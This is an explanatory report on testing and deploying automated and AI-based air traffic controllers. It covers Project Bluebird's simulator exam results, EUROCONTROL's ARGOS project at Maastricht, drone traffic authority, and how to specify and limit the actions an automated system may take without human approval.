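A large language model can work directly with the words that pilots and controllers exchange. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in the transcript of a real light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay. The models received each pilot message, along with the conversation so far, and wrote the reply.

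The models reliably sounded like controllers but often got the operational content wrong. Their own mistakes became part of the conversation, which led to more mistakes. In one case, a model kept answering "Roger" and failed to give the pilot the next facility and frequency. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it got the same message right. A practical design should therefore store clearances and frequencies in a database and supply them to the model each time, rather than rely on the model's record of what it said.

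This experiment tested radio dialogue, not separation. *AirTrafficGen* (2025) gives some indirect evidence about geometry. It asked models to write traffic scenarios in which no two aircraft interfered with each other. Random placement produced an average of 1.2 to 1.8 interfering pairs, depending on scenario length, while Gemini 2.5 Pro produced none at four of the five lengths and 0.1 at the other. So a strong model can reason about where aircraft will be, at least when it writes the traffic itself and has no deadline. Newer models may do better.

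*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) trains language models to choose manoeuvres for small drones, using simulator examples that follow consistent rules. It also describes more cautious designs, in which a conventional program finds the solutions and the language model only filters or ranks them according to a controller's wishes. These designs seem better suited to airliners for now, because if every option has passed a conflict check, a mistake by the model could lead to an inefficient manoeuvre but not an unsafe one.

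### Knock-on conflicts and the next sector

Solving one conflict often creates another. In the crossing example, a third aircraft 1,000 feet above the second might block a climb, while a fourth blocks the turn to the right. The methods differ mainly in how they respond to this. The Autoresolver drops any manoeuvre that causes a new conflict and looks for one that doesn't. This is simple and disturbs few aircraft, but it can fail to find a solution in heavy traffic. Mallard can keep the climb and move the third aircraft too. Falcon would plan all four together. Each broader approach finds more solutions, but it takes more computing and sends more instructions to crews outside the original conflict.

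The machine must also take account of coordination, the agreement between neighbouring controllers on where an aircraft will cross the sector boundary, at what level and at about what time. Standing rules settle most of this for routine flights, and controllers negotiate the rest. A 44-second delay may make the second aircraft late at the boundary, and a climb may bring it there at a level the next controller hasn't accepted. The machine must then restore the agreed level in time or request a new agreement. Mallard's emergency fallback gives up the agreed exit to separate the aircraft, without requesting a new agreement.

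A sector's neighbours also change during the day. Pepper and colleagues' simulation covers London's 32 basic sectors, which supervisors combine into between 5 and 15 working sectors. A machine that predicted only as far as its own sector's boundary could keep all aircraft inside it separated and still hand over two that will be in conflict a minute later. By then, as the TSAFE example shows, the next controller may have no turn available that keeps them 5 miles apart.

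## How well have automated controllers done when tested?

None of these designs controls real air traffic. Developers have tested them in simulators, and the strength of the evidence depends on how realistic the traffic is, which parts of the job the machine may skip and who grades it. Some of the most demanding published tests come from Project Bluebird, which produced Hawk, Falcon and Mallard. According to NATS, the project's original goal was an AI system that would direct traffic in part of the airspace during live trials, which would have been a world first. By late 2026, the project's best published result was Hawk's three passes out of four on an adapted version of a trainee controller's first simulator exam.

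### A simulated copy of London's airspace

The project built a "digital twin", a simulation that draws on data from the real system it copies. Pepper and colleagues report that it covers the en route airspace run by the London Area Control Centre and uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A user chooses one or more sectors to simulate. A machine or a person issues clearances to aircraft in those sectors, and the program calculates how each aircraft responds. Aircraft elsewhere repeat the paths they really flew.

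In the twin, as in real operations, the machine lacks some information. It receives a wind forecast, but the wind that moves the aircraft can differ from it. Simulated pilots take time to respond and can misunderstand an instruction. Two aircraft of the same type may climb or descend at different rates, within the range found in past flights.

The twin represents the busy lower airspace around London's airports only in simplified form, and someone has to set up radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand. The replayed aircraft cannot react to the machine. If the machine hands over an aircraft late or at an awkward level, traffic in the next sector carries on as recorded, whereas a real controller there would have to rearrange that traffic.

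### Turning a trainee's exam into a test for machines

New NATS trainees take a five-month basic course. They practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then are tested on unseen ones. Carvell and colleagues rebuilt both sets in the digital twin and called the result Machine Basic Training. Developers may run the practice exercises as often as they like but can't see the exam exercises.

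The copies had to contain the same conflicts as the originals. To check this, the researchers fed the twin the instructions that human trainees had given in the college's simulator, then compared the aircraft's paths in the two systems. In the three exam exercises, the average errors were about 0.2 to 0.3 miles horizontally and 10 to 40 feet vertically. College instructors had suggested limits of 2.5 miles and 500 feet. In the least accurate exercise, about 8% of aircraft exceeded a limit, and the researchers checked each of these to make sure no important conflict had appeared or vanished.

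Each machine controls traffic in three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watches each exercise, writes a report and grades every competency on a four-level scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then reads the reports together and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no numerical pass mark. An isolated slip will probably not fail a machine, but a pattern of errors may. To pass, the machine must be satisfactory in every competency.

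The machines were tested on four of the six competencies that human trainees must master: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. The test leaves out communication, because the machine sends its clearances straight to the simulator and doesn't have to speak or listen. It also leaves out human factors, such as how a trainee recovers from a mistake. The coordination test is limited, because the exercises fix each aircraft's exit level in advance and the machine doesn't negotiate with neighbouring controllers. A pass in coordination therefore mostly means that aircraft left the sector at the agreed levels. Testers may also switch off the wind for a machine that cannot allow for it, which would remove a major source of uncertainty.

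### Do the instructors agree?

An exam graded by people is useful only if the graders largely agree. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs, some controlled by human trainees and others by machines. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means two instructors ranked the runs identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Agreement was far lower when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

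The two figures give nearly the same information. For *m* instructors without tied scores, the average correlation equals (*m*W − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1), so a W of 0.64 among seven instructors implies an average correlation of 0.58, which is moderate agreement. By a standard formula for combining markers, the average of seven instructors' scores would have a reliability of about 0.91, but an exam run has one instructor, and the final grade depends on a few people.

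Instructors agreed with each other about as well when grading machines as when grading humans. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out a shared prejudice. If the instructors all disliked unfamiliar techniques, they would consistently mark down a machine that was safe but unusual, and their agreement would still be high.

### The grades

The rule-based Hawk and the plan-optimising Falcon took the exam in January 2025. A revised Hawk took it again in August.

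| Candidate and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Falcon got its one pass because its developers had required every plan to use the correct exit. Hawk's individual marks for controlling were higher than Falcon's. Hawk's rules came from controllers, so instructors recognised its techniques, while Falcon tended to produce highly optimised paths rather than orderly, repeatable ones.

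In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their exit levels, and one missed by so much that it involved two other sectors. The assessor also thought Hawk's plans didn't always account for the bigger picture. The developers changed its rules to identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level, and the assessor noted the early positioning as evidence of planning.

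This is real progress in seven months, but the retest was probably easier than a first attempt. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so Hawk seems to have been tested on the same ones twice. The exercises were hidden from its developers before the first attempt, but by the second they had read detailed reports on what went wrong. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show how much of the improvement carries over to new traffic.

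Pepper and colleagues rate the revised Hawk "close to a passing grade" and think that current agents are nearing human performance in routine scenarios. That seems generous, because Hawk failed the most important competency and a human who passes this exam only moves on to advanced training. Procter and colleagues found that working controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon in later sessions often judged them to fall short of good controlling. One controller said that "you become a lot more negative" when an agent fails to plan early for a pair of aircraft, and the feeling grew as the agent repeated the failure.

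### No lost separation, and still a fail

Neither machine let two aircraft come closer than the separation minimum, but the instructors failed both on safety because the machines had not ensured separation. Some pairs of aircraft would have come too close without a later instruction.

Falcon failed to ensure safety in several situations. The assessor counted six failures by Hawk to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, which Hawk made safe only by assigning headings afterwards. These seven errors occurred in 90 minutes, or about one every 13 minutes.

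Such errors matter even when they cause no breach, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a failure to ensure separation leads to a breach only if the next instruction doesn't get through, and that this happens one time in 1,000. At six failures every 90 minutes, testers would wait 250 hours on average to see one breach. But ten sectors open for 16 hours a day would together reach 250 hours in less than two days. A short test that counts only breaches would therefore almost certainly miss a fault that would cause several breaches a week across those sectors.

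A machine that caused two breaches an hour on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 90 minutes without one, so a clean record of that length is very weak evidence of safety. Six recorded failures are much more informative, and each gives developers a specific situation to fix.

The instructors' standard of ensured separation seems right for a machine until it has some other protection against lost communication, because a late correction can't reach a crew whose radio has failed. The case for the standard is weaker for a slow climb. Human controllers get distracted and can watch only a few aircraft at once, but a machine that checks every pair at each radar update might safely leave this problem until later, since it could detect the slow climb within seconds and correct it.

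### When the machine thinks too slowly

One agent failed partly because the exam ran in real time. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, told the air navigation trade body CANSO in an interview, *Exploring the potential of AI*, that the team had to limit how far ahead the agent could plan so that it could keep up. It then responded quickly but sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon didn't name the agent, but it was presumably Falcon, since Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance.

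Cannon called this exam a "live trial", but the traffic was simulated. What made it live was the clock and the watching instructor.

He concluded that the design was sound and the problem was processing power, so the team would speed up the code and enter the agent again. That may be right about planning, but it is more doubtful for safety, because a faster search still optimises whatever goals its developers wrote down. If those goals don't require aircraft to stay separated when an instruction is lost, Falcon could find better plans and still fail for the same reason. A second set of grades would help to settle this, but Carvell and colleagues give August results only for Hawk.

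Mallard could have a worse problem because it simulates every plan before acting. It is supposed to repeat its whole cycle every few seconds, but the digital twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so simulating the next hour takes about 72 seconds. In the worst case described earlier, one decision needs 156 simulations, which would take just over three hours if run one after another at that speed. Simulations of simpler traffic run up to four times faster, and Kent and colleagues propose testing several remedies at once on separate processor cores. Both would help, but in heavy traffic Mallard would probably also need a much faster, less detailed simulator, which would make its safety checks less accurate.

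Mallard's results are preliminary. Kent and colleagues showed active UK controllers and instructors its reasoning on example scenarios. These reviewers said the reasoning broadly resembled their own and the proposed manoeuvres were sound, but they suggested changes to how Mallard ranks its remedies. In early tests on a few of the training exercises, with isolated conflicts, Mallard found remedies that caused no further breaches. The researchers gave no success rate and had not yet tested it on the full exam.

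This way of testing Mallard is also circular, because Mallard checks its plans with the same digital twin that the testers use to evaluate them. If the twin makes a type of aircraft descend too slowly, Mallard's check and the test will share that error, and the plan will pass. A fairer test would run Mallard's plans in a simulator that somebody else built.

### Controllers that learn

There is less evidence on learned controllers. Project Bluebird had developed five mature agents by early 2026, using methods that included reinforcement learning, but the two rounds of exams tested only the rule-based and optimising agents.

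The better version of the project's reinforcement-learning system lost separation once in 100 runs. That result is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. Its task was also much narrower than the trainee exam's, with no climbs, descents or third aircraft.

Researchers make such simplifications because reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of simulated practice. They also often give their systems perfect information or let aircraft manoeuvre more freely than real ones can. Carvell and colleagues blame these simplifications for much of the field's slow progress, because a system that masters the simplified problem may have learned little about the real one. Their own results suggest that this is only part of the explanation, since Hawk and Falcon also failed, although their task was much more realistic.

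Ghazanfari and colleagues tested language models on radio dialogue but not on separation, which the Bluebird exam tests without the radio. A human trainee has to do both at once, as well as correct misheard instructions and fit urgent messages into a busy frequency. Even if a language model and a separation program each did well alone, the pair might not manage this together, because delays and misunderstandings in one would affect the other.

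### From recorded traffic to live traffic

Before attempting live data, the Bluebird team tested its most advanced agent on recorded traffic. Karp and Iannotta report in Aerospace America that the agent controlled the London Middle sector, from 20,000 to 30,000 feet, while human controllers directed recorded traffic in the sector above. The Alan Turing Institute called the results "promising" but gave no figures. The controllers' comments also helped correct the twin, since they sometimes pointed out that an aircraft would never have entered where it did or that a sector was the wrong shape.

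The next planned step was a shadow trial in 2026. The agent would receive live information about real flights and send its instructions to copies of those aircraft in the digital twin. Researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers handling the same traffic. Data would flow only outwards from the operations room, so the agent's instructions could not reach a real aircraft.

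It is unclear whether the shadow trial has taken place. In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) still described it as an aim and said that the software for handling live data was in development. Pepper and colleagues said at the same time that a live feed already let the twin reproduce current traffic with little delay, so part of the connection was evidently working. Project Bluebird does not appear to have published results from a shadow trial since. In November, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) said that the details of how such agents might be deployed remained unspecified.

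NATS (2026) announced that a platform built on the twin had meanwhile helped to assess people applying for controller training in autumn 2025, the first use of its digital-twin technology in live recruitment.

If the shadow trial goes ahead, its results will need careful interpretation, because the agent's traffic will soon stop matching the real traffic. If the agent slows an aircraft by 20 knots and the human controller doesn't, after 15 minutes the simulated aircraft will be 5 miles behind the real one, which is a full separation minimum. After that, live data can't show whether the agent's plan would have worked, and the researchers must rely on the simulator again.

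The comparison with humans could also be unfair in either direction. The controllers' results would come from real aircraft and the agent's from simulated ones, so an error in the simulator could look like a difference in skill. The twin can already simulate the controllers' own clearances, so one remedy is to compare those simulated results with the agent's. This would still slightly favour the agent, because controllers adjust their instructions to what the real aircraft do, and those adjustments may not suit the simulated ones.

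Researchers could avoid much of this by resetting the twin to the real traffic every few minutes and recording what the agent would do next. That would test its individual decisions on real data, but not how it handles the consequences of its earlier decisions. A good trial would use both methods.

### Comparing the evidence

At 50 times real speed, one copy of the twin can simulate 1,200 hours of a sector's traffic in a day, compared with the hour and a half in one agent's exam. No instructor could watch all of it, so a program has to do the scoring. The twin can count breaches, clearances and missed exit levels, and measure fuel burned. It also has indicators for ensured separation. If those indicators matched the instructors' judgements on the same runs, developers could use them to search thousands of hours of simulated traffic for the kind of error that Hawk made.

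| Kind of test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulation | How often common errors occur, and whether a change to the design reduces them | Faults that the scoring program doesn't measure or the simulator doesn't reproduce |
| Expert-marked simulation | Whether the technique is sound, even when no breach occurs | Rare failures, and anything outside the exercises |
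| Shadow trial | Whether the machine copes with real traffic and with late, missing or faulty data | How crews and neighbouring controllers would respond to its instructions |
| Live control | How the machine, crews and neighbouring controllers work together | Rare failures, and how the machine would do without its supervisor |

Live control gives the strongest evidence that the whole arrangement works, but its results can still mislead. A trial with airliners would surely have a human controller ready to step in. If that person corrected one instruction in 50 and no aircraft lost separation, the result would reflect the work of both the controller and the machine. To judge the machine alone, researchers would have to log each correction and simulate what would have happened without it.

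This kind of evidence was still missing for en route separation at the start of 2026. Carvell and colleagues considered Eurocontrol's ARGOS prototype the closest candidate, but it was not yet in operation.

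## What limits should be set on the system's authority?

Before a machine controls live traffic, someone has to write down what it may do without human approval, including which aircraft it may turn, how far, on what data and until when. Engineers often summarise this authority as a "level of autonomy", a number that rises as the machine does more, but a single number is too coarse to specify these limits.

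### One turn on four scales

A level of automation leaves out much about an action such as the 15-degree turn that keeps two converging aircraft apart. Sheridan and Verplank published the best-known scale of levels in 1978, for remotely operated robots. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) sets out its ten levels alongside those in the European ATM Master Plan, the roadmap for modernising Europe's air traffic management. The scale in the Master Plan's 2025 edition runs from Level 0, where Europe is now, to Level 4, which the plan aims to reach by 2045. This edition dropped an earlier Level 5, which had no human operator.

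The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels, each split in two. At 1A and 1B the AI assists a person. At 2A it carries out what a person directs, and at 2B it decides and acts under supervision. At 3A a person steps in only after an alert, and at 3B nobody supervises. NASA's grid, from Idris and colleagues, has 16 cells, formed by two axes with four steps each. The first axis runs from human control through shared and supervisory control to machine control. The second runs from centralised control by the ground provider, through collaborative and delegated control, to fully distributed control by aircraft and their operators.

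| Scale | Sends the turn if the controller approves | Sends it after 30 seconds unless the controller cancels | Sends it at once and informs the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan, 1 to 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Master Plan, 0 to 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| EASA, 1A to 3B | 2A | 2B | 2B |
| NASA grid | Shared, centralised | Supervisory, centralised | Supervisory, centralised |

Only Sheridan's scale distinguishes between giving the controller 30 seconds to stop the turn and telling the controller afterwards. If software on the aircraft chose the same turn under rules set by the ground provider, the function would move from centralised to delegated control on NASA's grid, which is the only one of the four that shows where the decision is made. Its place on the other three scales would stay the same.

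*A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, by Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, extends the grid to five levels on each axis. Under its version of delegated control, the central provider can intervene when needed. Under "distributed control with oversight", the provider can intervene only if the aircraft or operator invites it, so it could no longer withdraw the authority on its own. The framework also lets a function change cells during a flight, depending on how soon separation would be lost, how many drones each pilot is handling and whether the control link works. When that link fails, a drone has to make its own decisions, whatever level its designers intended.

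None of the four scales measures the size of the action. A machine allowed to turn one aircraft at 3 a.m. and one allowed to empty a sector at noon could both be at Level 3 of the Master Plan. At Level 4 the machine decides and acts silently "within the confines of a predefined scope" and requests supervision outside it, so the definition of that scope contains almost everything a regulator would want to know.

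### Writing the scope down

A usable scope needs at least eight parts. The numbers below are illustrative, for a machine that may resolve simple conflicts at night.

| Part of the limit | Example | How software could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Resolve conflicts between two aircraft | Block any instruction that doesn't match a conflict on the current list |
| Permitted actions | Turns of up to 20 degrees and level changes of 1,000 feet, by data link | Compare each outgoing message with the list |
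| Airspace and complexity | One sector, at most 12 aircraft, no third aircraft predicted within 10 miles at an overlapping level | Count tracks and run the conflict prediction at every radar update |
| Time horizon | Conflicts 4 to 12 minutes away | Compare the predicted loss of separation with the clock |
| Size and reversibility | Under 2 minutes of delay, with separation ensured if no later message arrives | Simulate the manoeuvre with and without the later messages |
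| Quality of data | Two independent sensors agree to within 0.5 miles | Test the differences between their positions |
| Duration | 1 a.m. to 3 a.m., renewed each night | Let the permission expire automatically |
| Grant and withdrawal | The supervisor grants it, and the supervisor or sector controller can withdraw it | Verify who signed the permission and that it is still valid |

Limits on function, permitted actions and duration are easy to check, because the software only compares a message or a time with a stored value. Limits on complexity and reversibility depend on predictions, so an error in the trajectory predictor can make a forbidden action appear permitted. The check should therefore use different software from the program that proposed the action. A later section covers these independent monitors.

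"Reversible" needs an exact definition because a turn can't be undone. After one minute on a heading 15 degrees off its track, an aircraft at 480 knots is 2 miles to one side, and the controller can only redirect it from there. A workable test is whether, at every moment until a person could realistically respond, at least one further instruction would still keep the aircraft separated from all other traffic. A small turn in an empty sector passes easily, but the same turn may fail if another aircraft is flying parallel 7 miles away.

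The system's authority should be harder to extend than to reduce. The system may reduce its own authority when its data deteriorate, and the controller may withdraw it immediately, but only the supervisor should be able to restore or extend it. Otherwise, an intermittently faulty sensor would repeatedly switch the system's authority off and on.

Adding conditions also reduces the time the machine has authority to act. If each of the eight checks passed 95% of the time and they failed independently, all eight would pass only 66% of the time, leaving the machine without authority for a third of its shift. Real failures would tend to occur together, so the loss would be somewhat smaller. Even so, a designer who tightens every limit for safety may get a machine that keeps handing work back to the controller.

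### ARGOS at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. It handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025 (EUROCONTROL, 2026). Its project for automating part of that work is the ATC Real Groundbreaking Operational System (ARGOS).

EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019) describes the starting idea as a system for handling traffic between 1 and 3 a.m. It also describes a 2017 study, which found that the Maastricht centre was developing products without a dedicated focus on automation and cast doubt on whether automating one task after another would ever lead to full automation. The strategy compares two paths. On Path A, engineers automate more and more functions for all traffic, until people are mostly monitoring decisions they no longer make. On Path B, which Maastricht chose, they automate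 everything for a restricted set of traffic and then relax the restrictions.

*Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) gives the main argument for this choice. (Tisza works at the Maastricht centre.) Checking a machine's proposed solution can take a controller as long as solving the problem from scratch. If the machine instead has full control of some flights and the controller has full control of the others, neither repeats the other's work, and the controller stays in practice.

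The strategy aims to fully automate the planning done before flights arrive, fully automate separation in basic traffic, and support controllers' decisions in complex traffic. De Rooij describes three modes for ARGOS. In the advisory mode, ARGOS suggests a plan for every flight and sends only what the controller approves. In the shared mode, an algorithm assigns some flights to ARGOS, which carries out its own plans for them. The controller handles the rest and can take back any flight. This mode uses two levels of automation at once in one sector, so no single level could describe it. In the most automated mode, ARGOS controls every flight and alerts the controller when one falls outside its "comfort zone".

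ARGOS plans by rules that controllers would recognise. Hendrickx lists the initial requirements in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*. ARGOS must keep traffic free of conflicts, sequence it at the exit, keep flights inside the sector and produce stable solutions. It also tries to send each flight straight to its exit point, climb it as soon as possible and descend it as late as possible. More advanced requirements include avoiding active military areas and digitising the centre's agreements with its neighbours. Machine learning is meant to help predict speeds and vertical rates.

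The required distance between aircraft grows the further ahead the system predicts. In the 2019 strategy it was 5 miles for the present moment, 5.5 miles one minute ahead and 6.5 miles eight minutes ahead. Hendrickx's later figures for the same times are 5, 6 and 8 miles. With the steady speed errors assumed in the crossing example, the error in the predicted distance eight minutes ahead has a standard deviation of about 1.5 miles. A pair planned to pass at 6.5 miles would breach the 5-mile minimum about 16% of the time, and a pair planned to pass at 8 miles about 2% of the time.

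ARGOS would also check that aircraft follow its instructions. After sending a new level, it would compare that level with the one the crew has selected. After sending a new route, it would compare that route with the path in the aircraft's flight management computer, which some aircraft can transmit to the ground. De Rooij reports that only about 130 of Maastricht's 5,500 daily flights (about 2%) had the necessary connection in 2024, and that 800 were expected to have it in 2026. If ARGOS may send only route changes it can verify this way, aircraft equipment will limit its authority for years.

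#### Which flights are basic?

About 80% of Maastricht's traffic is climbing or descending, according to the 2019 strategy. Overflights at a constant level are the obvious candidates for automation, but ARGOS would also have to handle some climbing or descending flights to relieve controllers of much work.

De Rooij asked 15 Maastricht controllers to rate the complexity of 36 individual flights, each added to a snapshot of real traffic. The controllers disagreed about flights in the middle of the range but reliably identified the simplest and the most complex. When they blamed other aircraft for a flight's complexity, these were disproportionately aircraft that overlapped with it in altitude and came within 10 miles of it. Encouragingly, software can compute both conditions. An early version could be crude, as long as it never assigned a hard flight to the machine, because leaving an easy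 flight with the controller does little harm.

Dividing flights between the machine and the controller at random would work badly. Among 20 aircraft there are 190 pairs. If each side controls 10 aircraft, 100 of those pairs, or 53%, are split between the two sides. Any conflict in a split pair is "mixed", meaning that neither side controls both aircraft. Even if the machine takes only four aircraft, 34% of pairs are split. The algorithm therefore has to keep aircraft that are likely to interact on the same side.

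Trials with Maastricht controllers support this. The trials used a Delft University of Technology simulator and a simple rule-based program, so they tested the idea behind ARGOS but not ARGOS itself. In the first trial, six controllers each handled 104 flights over 95 minutes and could give any flight to the machine or take it back. Most ignored the suggested division of flights. They often kept a flight until its difficult climb or descent was over, and they frequently took one back only because the program could not send it on a direct route. In a later, more realistic trial, de Rooij fixed the machine's share at half. Controllers preferred a division based on interactions between flights to one based on traffic flows, and the interaction-based division led to fewer mixed conflicts and slightly shorter routes.

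Mixed conflicts still occurred, partly because the program did not follow the agreements with neighbouring centres that controllers follow by habit. The trials are good evidence about which division of flights controllers will accept, but they had no wind, radio conversation or planned equipment failures, so they are weak evidence about safety.

#### Where ARGOS stood in late 2026

Some results of the project are already in use. In 2020 the centre began colouring occupied levels in the menus where controllers enter clearances. In 2024 it added a display that shows which combinations of heading and level are free of conflicts for the next eight minutes. Both tools leave the decision to the controller.

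The part that would act by itself was still in development. EUROCONTROL's *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026), a call for tenders that closed on 22 June, sought a programmer for the controllers' interface, preferably with experience of large operational systems and safety standards. EUROCONTROL's *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026) reports that the organisation signed a contract on 23 July for a programmer to work on the ARGOS prototype for up to three years. The call for tenders suggests some preparation for operational use, but a prototype contract that may run until 2029 does not suggest that full automation was close. The 2019 strategy had sketched how the centre might divide basic and complex traffic in December 2028.

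EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes autonomous execution only "under certain conditions" and gives night traffic as its example. Night traffic is a sensible place to begin because the sector has few aircraft, and one controller could take over all of them if ARGOS stopped.

### Drones: dividing authority by airspace and supplier

Managers of drone traffic set the limits of authority by area of airspace instead of by type of flight. In the United States, the FAA makes the rules and decides where drones may fly, while private service suppliers plan flights for their customers inside those areas. This is delegated control on NASA's grid.

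The FAA's system for approving drone flights near airports uses an authority limit that software can check. The FAA has divided much of the controlled airspace around airports into small squares and published a maximum height for each. A drone pilot asks for permission through an approved supplier. Software grants it within seconds if the requested height is at or below the square's maximum; otherwise, a person at the FAA has to consider the request. The software only has to compare two numbers because people did the difficult safety analysis in advance, when they chose the heights.

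Suppliers also need a rule for conflicts between their customers. Under a standard from ASTM, each supplier registers the block of airspace a drone will use and when. Before registering a new plan, a supplier must show that it has the current version of other plans nearby, which stops two suppliers from unknowingly reserving the same space. If plans of equal priority overlap, the supplier with the new plan must change it and has no authority to move a competitor's drone.

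A system's authority can be limited by area, as in U-space, the European Union's drone traffic management system. National authorities designate the airspace where U-space applies. Where that airspace lies inside controlled airspace, air traffic controllers can temporarily close part of it to drones so that a crewed aircraft can pass.

A boundary on a map is much easier to check than a forecast of which flights will interact. Such a boundary suits small drones because they can usually wait on the ground and planners can reserve generous blocks of airspace for them. Airliners at cruising level can't stop, and they cross a sector in minutes. Most controllers in de Rooij's first trial rejected an arrangement in which the machine ran one sector and they ran the next. Two competing suppliers inside one sector would be worse still, because conflicts between their customers would resemble the mixed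 conflicts at Maastricht, with a commercial interest added on each side.

### A failing radar in a busy sector

An authority limit can be tested on a single incident. Suppose an en route sector can handle 63 aircraft an hour and 55 are due. While the sector controller is busy, one radar's positions start to disagree with both ADS-B and a second radar, and the diagnostic program described earlier identifies a misaligned antenna as the cause.

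| Step | Machine's authority | Who can stop or approve it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Acts | Nobody needs to | A false alert costs a few seconds of attention, while a missing one leaves the controller trusting bad positions |
| Switch to another source | Acts if the old feed is dead; acts unless vetoed if it is only suspect | Controller or technician | A blank screen has no value to lose, but a wrong diagnosis could replace good data with bad |
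| Restart the radar | Only recommends | Technician | Once another source is working there is no hurry, and a restart removes the radar from every sector that uses it |
| Reduce sector capacity | Acts unless vetoed, by a limited amount for 30 minutes | Traffic manager | Aircraft keep arriving while people discuss it, and a needless cut costs little |
| Issue a clearance | Only recommends | Controller | The positions behind the clearance are the ones in doubt, and the controller may have given instructions by voice |
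| Close the sector | Only recommends | Supervisor | Neighbouring sectors must absorb dozens of aircraft, and reopening takes time |

The system's authority to take a step depends on how much harm a wrong action would do, how much harm delay would do, and whether a person has information that the system lacks. Its authority therefore does not rise or fall steadily with the seriousness of the step. For example, it may cut the flow of traffic but may not restart the radar, although the restart sounds more technical and less important.

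The queue formula used for the three-hour airport loss can also estimate the delay from the capacity cut. If the machine cuts the sector from 63 to 45 aircraft an hour for 30 minutes, demand exceeds capacity by 10 aircraft an hour during the cut, and capacity exceeds demand by 8 an hour afterwards. The total delay is about 2.8 aircraft-hours, which is tolerable even if the radar turns out to be healthy. A three-hour cut would cause 36 times as much delay. The machine's permission should therefore expire after half an hour unless a traffic manager renews it.

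### Cases that defeat a simple limit

An aircraft can be in the middle of a manoeuvre when the machine's authority ends. In the crossing example, one way to delay the second aircraft was to turn it 31 degrees off its route and turn it back after 21 miles. The detour takes about five minutes. If the machine's authority expired after two minutes, the aircraft would be 8 miles off its route and still flying away from it, and the machine could not instruct it to turn back.

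Checking the complete manoeuvre before it begins solves this when the boundary is a fixed time or place. The machine could also send the outward and return legs as one route clearance. But traffic complexity can cross a limit without warning, for example when a thirteenth aircraft enters a sector with a limit of 12. The machine should then start no new manoeuvres, show the controller which ones are unfinished, and keep authority to complete them until the controller takes over. Separate thresholds for losing and regaining authority would prevent constant switching. For example, the machine might lose authority at 13 aircraft and become eligible to regain it only at 10. Ensured separation makes this much safer, because the machine's authority can then end at any moment without creating a conflict.

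Designers must also decide whether the system should treat a controller's silence as consent or refusal when a proposal's deadline passes. As a rough example, suppose 5 of every 100 proposals are bad, and the controller notices 80% of proposals in time and judges those correctly. On average, the 20 missed proposals include 1 bad one and 19 good ones. Treating silence as consent lets the bad one through, while treating it as refusal loses the 19 good ones. Consent is therefore the better default unless a bad action does more than 19 times as much harm as losing a good one. It may well be the better default for a small turn eight minutes ahead, but not for closing a sector.

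The deadline for the controller to respond should depend on the traffic rather than a fixed setting such as 30 seconds. If a conflict is eight minutes away and a gentle turn would still resolve it at five minutes, the controller can have nearly three minutes. The system could use part of that time to ask someone else, such as the planning controller or the supervisor. It should also look for signs that someone is at the workstation, because silence from a controller who has just cleared three other aircraft means something different from silence at a workstation that nobody has touched for ten minutes.

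Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden effect. Suppose the system may cut a sector's capacity by 10% at a time but may not close the sector. Repeated cuts could nearly close it, even though each one was within the limit. Similarly, a series of small turns could take an aircraft far off its route, and repeated five-minute delays could all fall on one airline.

The remedy is to limit the total change from a baseline that a person approved. In the example, the system might be barred from cutting capacity below 70% of the figure the traffic manager last confirmed, however many steps it takes. The baseline must not move when the system acts, or each cut would lower the floor for the next. If several automated systems can affect the same sector, they need to share one limit on the total change. Otherwise, a fault monitor and a flow-planning program could each make the full permitted cut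 in response to the same radar failure.

The hardest case for any list of permitted actions is when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose the radar fault has removed the system's authority to issue clearances, two aircraft are 60 seconds from losing separation, and the controller does not respond. A rule against issuing clearances on doubtful data would prevent the system from turning either aircraft, but a turn calculated from false positions might bring them closer together.

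A small emergency permission could cover some of these cases. It would apply only in the last minute, only if independent sources show that the aircraft are converging, and only to the least disruptive action that works. For a misaligned antenna, a level change is better than a turn, because the antenna error corrupts the aircraft's horizontal position, while the altitude comes from its own transponder and may still be quite accurate. The machine would still have to check for traffic above and below, with extra room for the horizontal error. If no source is reliable enough even for that, the machine should use the remaining time to get a person's attention, and leave the last layer of protection to the collision-avoidance equipment on board.

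More generally, designers should make the system evaluate doing nothing as it would any other option, including by predicting the harm that could result. Inaction looks safe in a list of permissions only because it doesn't require permission.

### Narrow limits and the hardest moments

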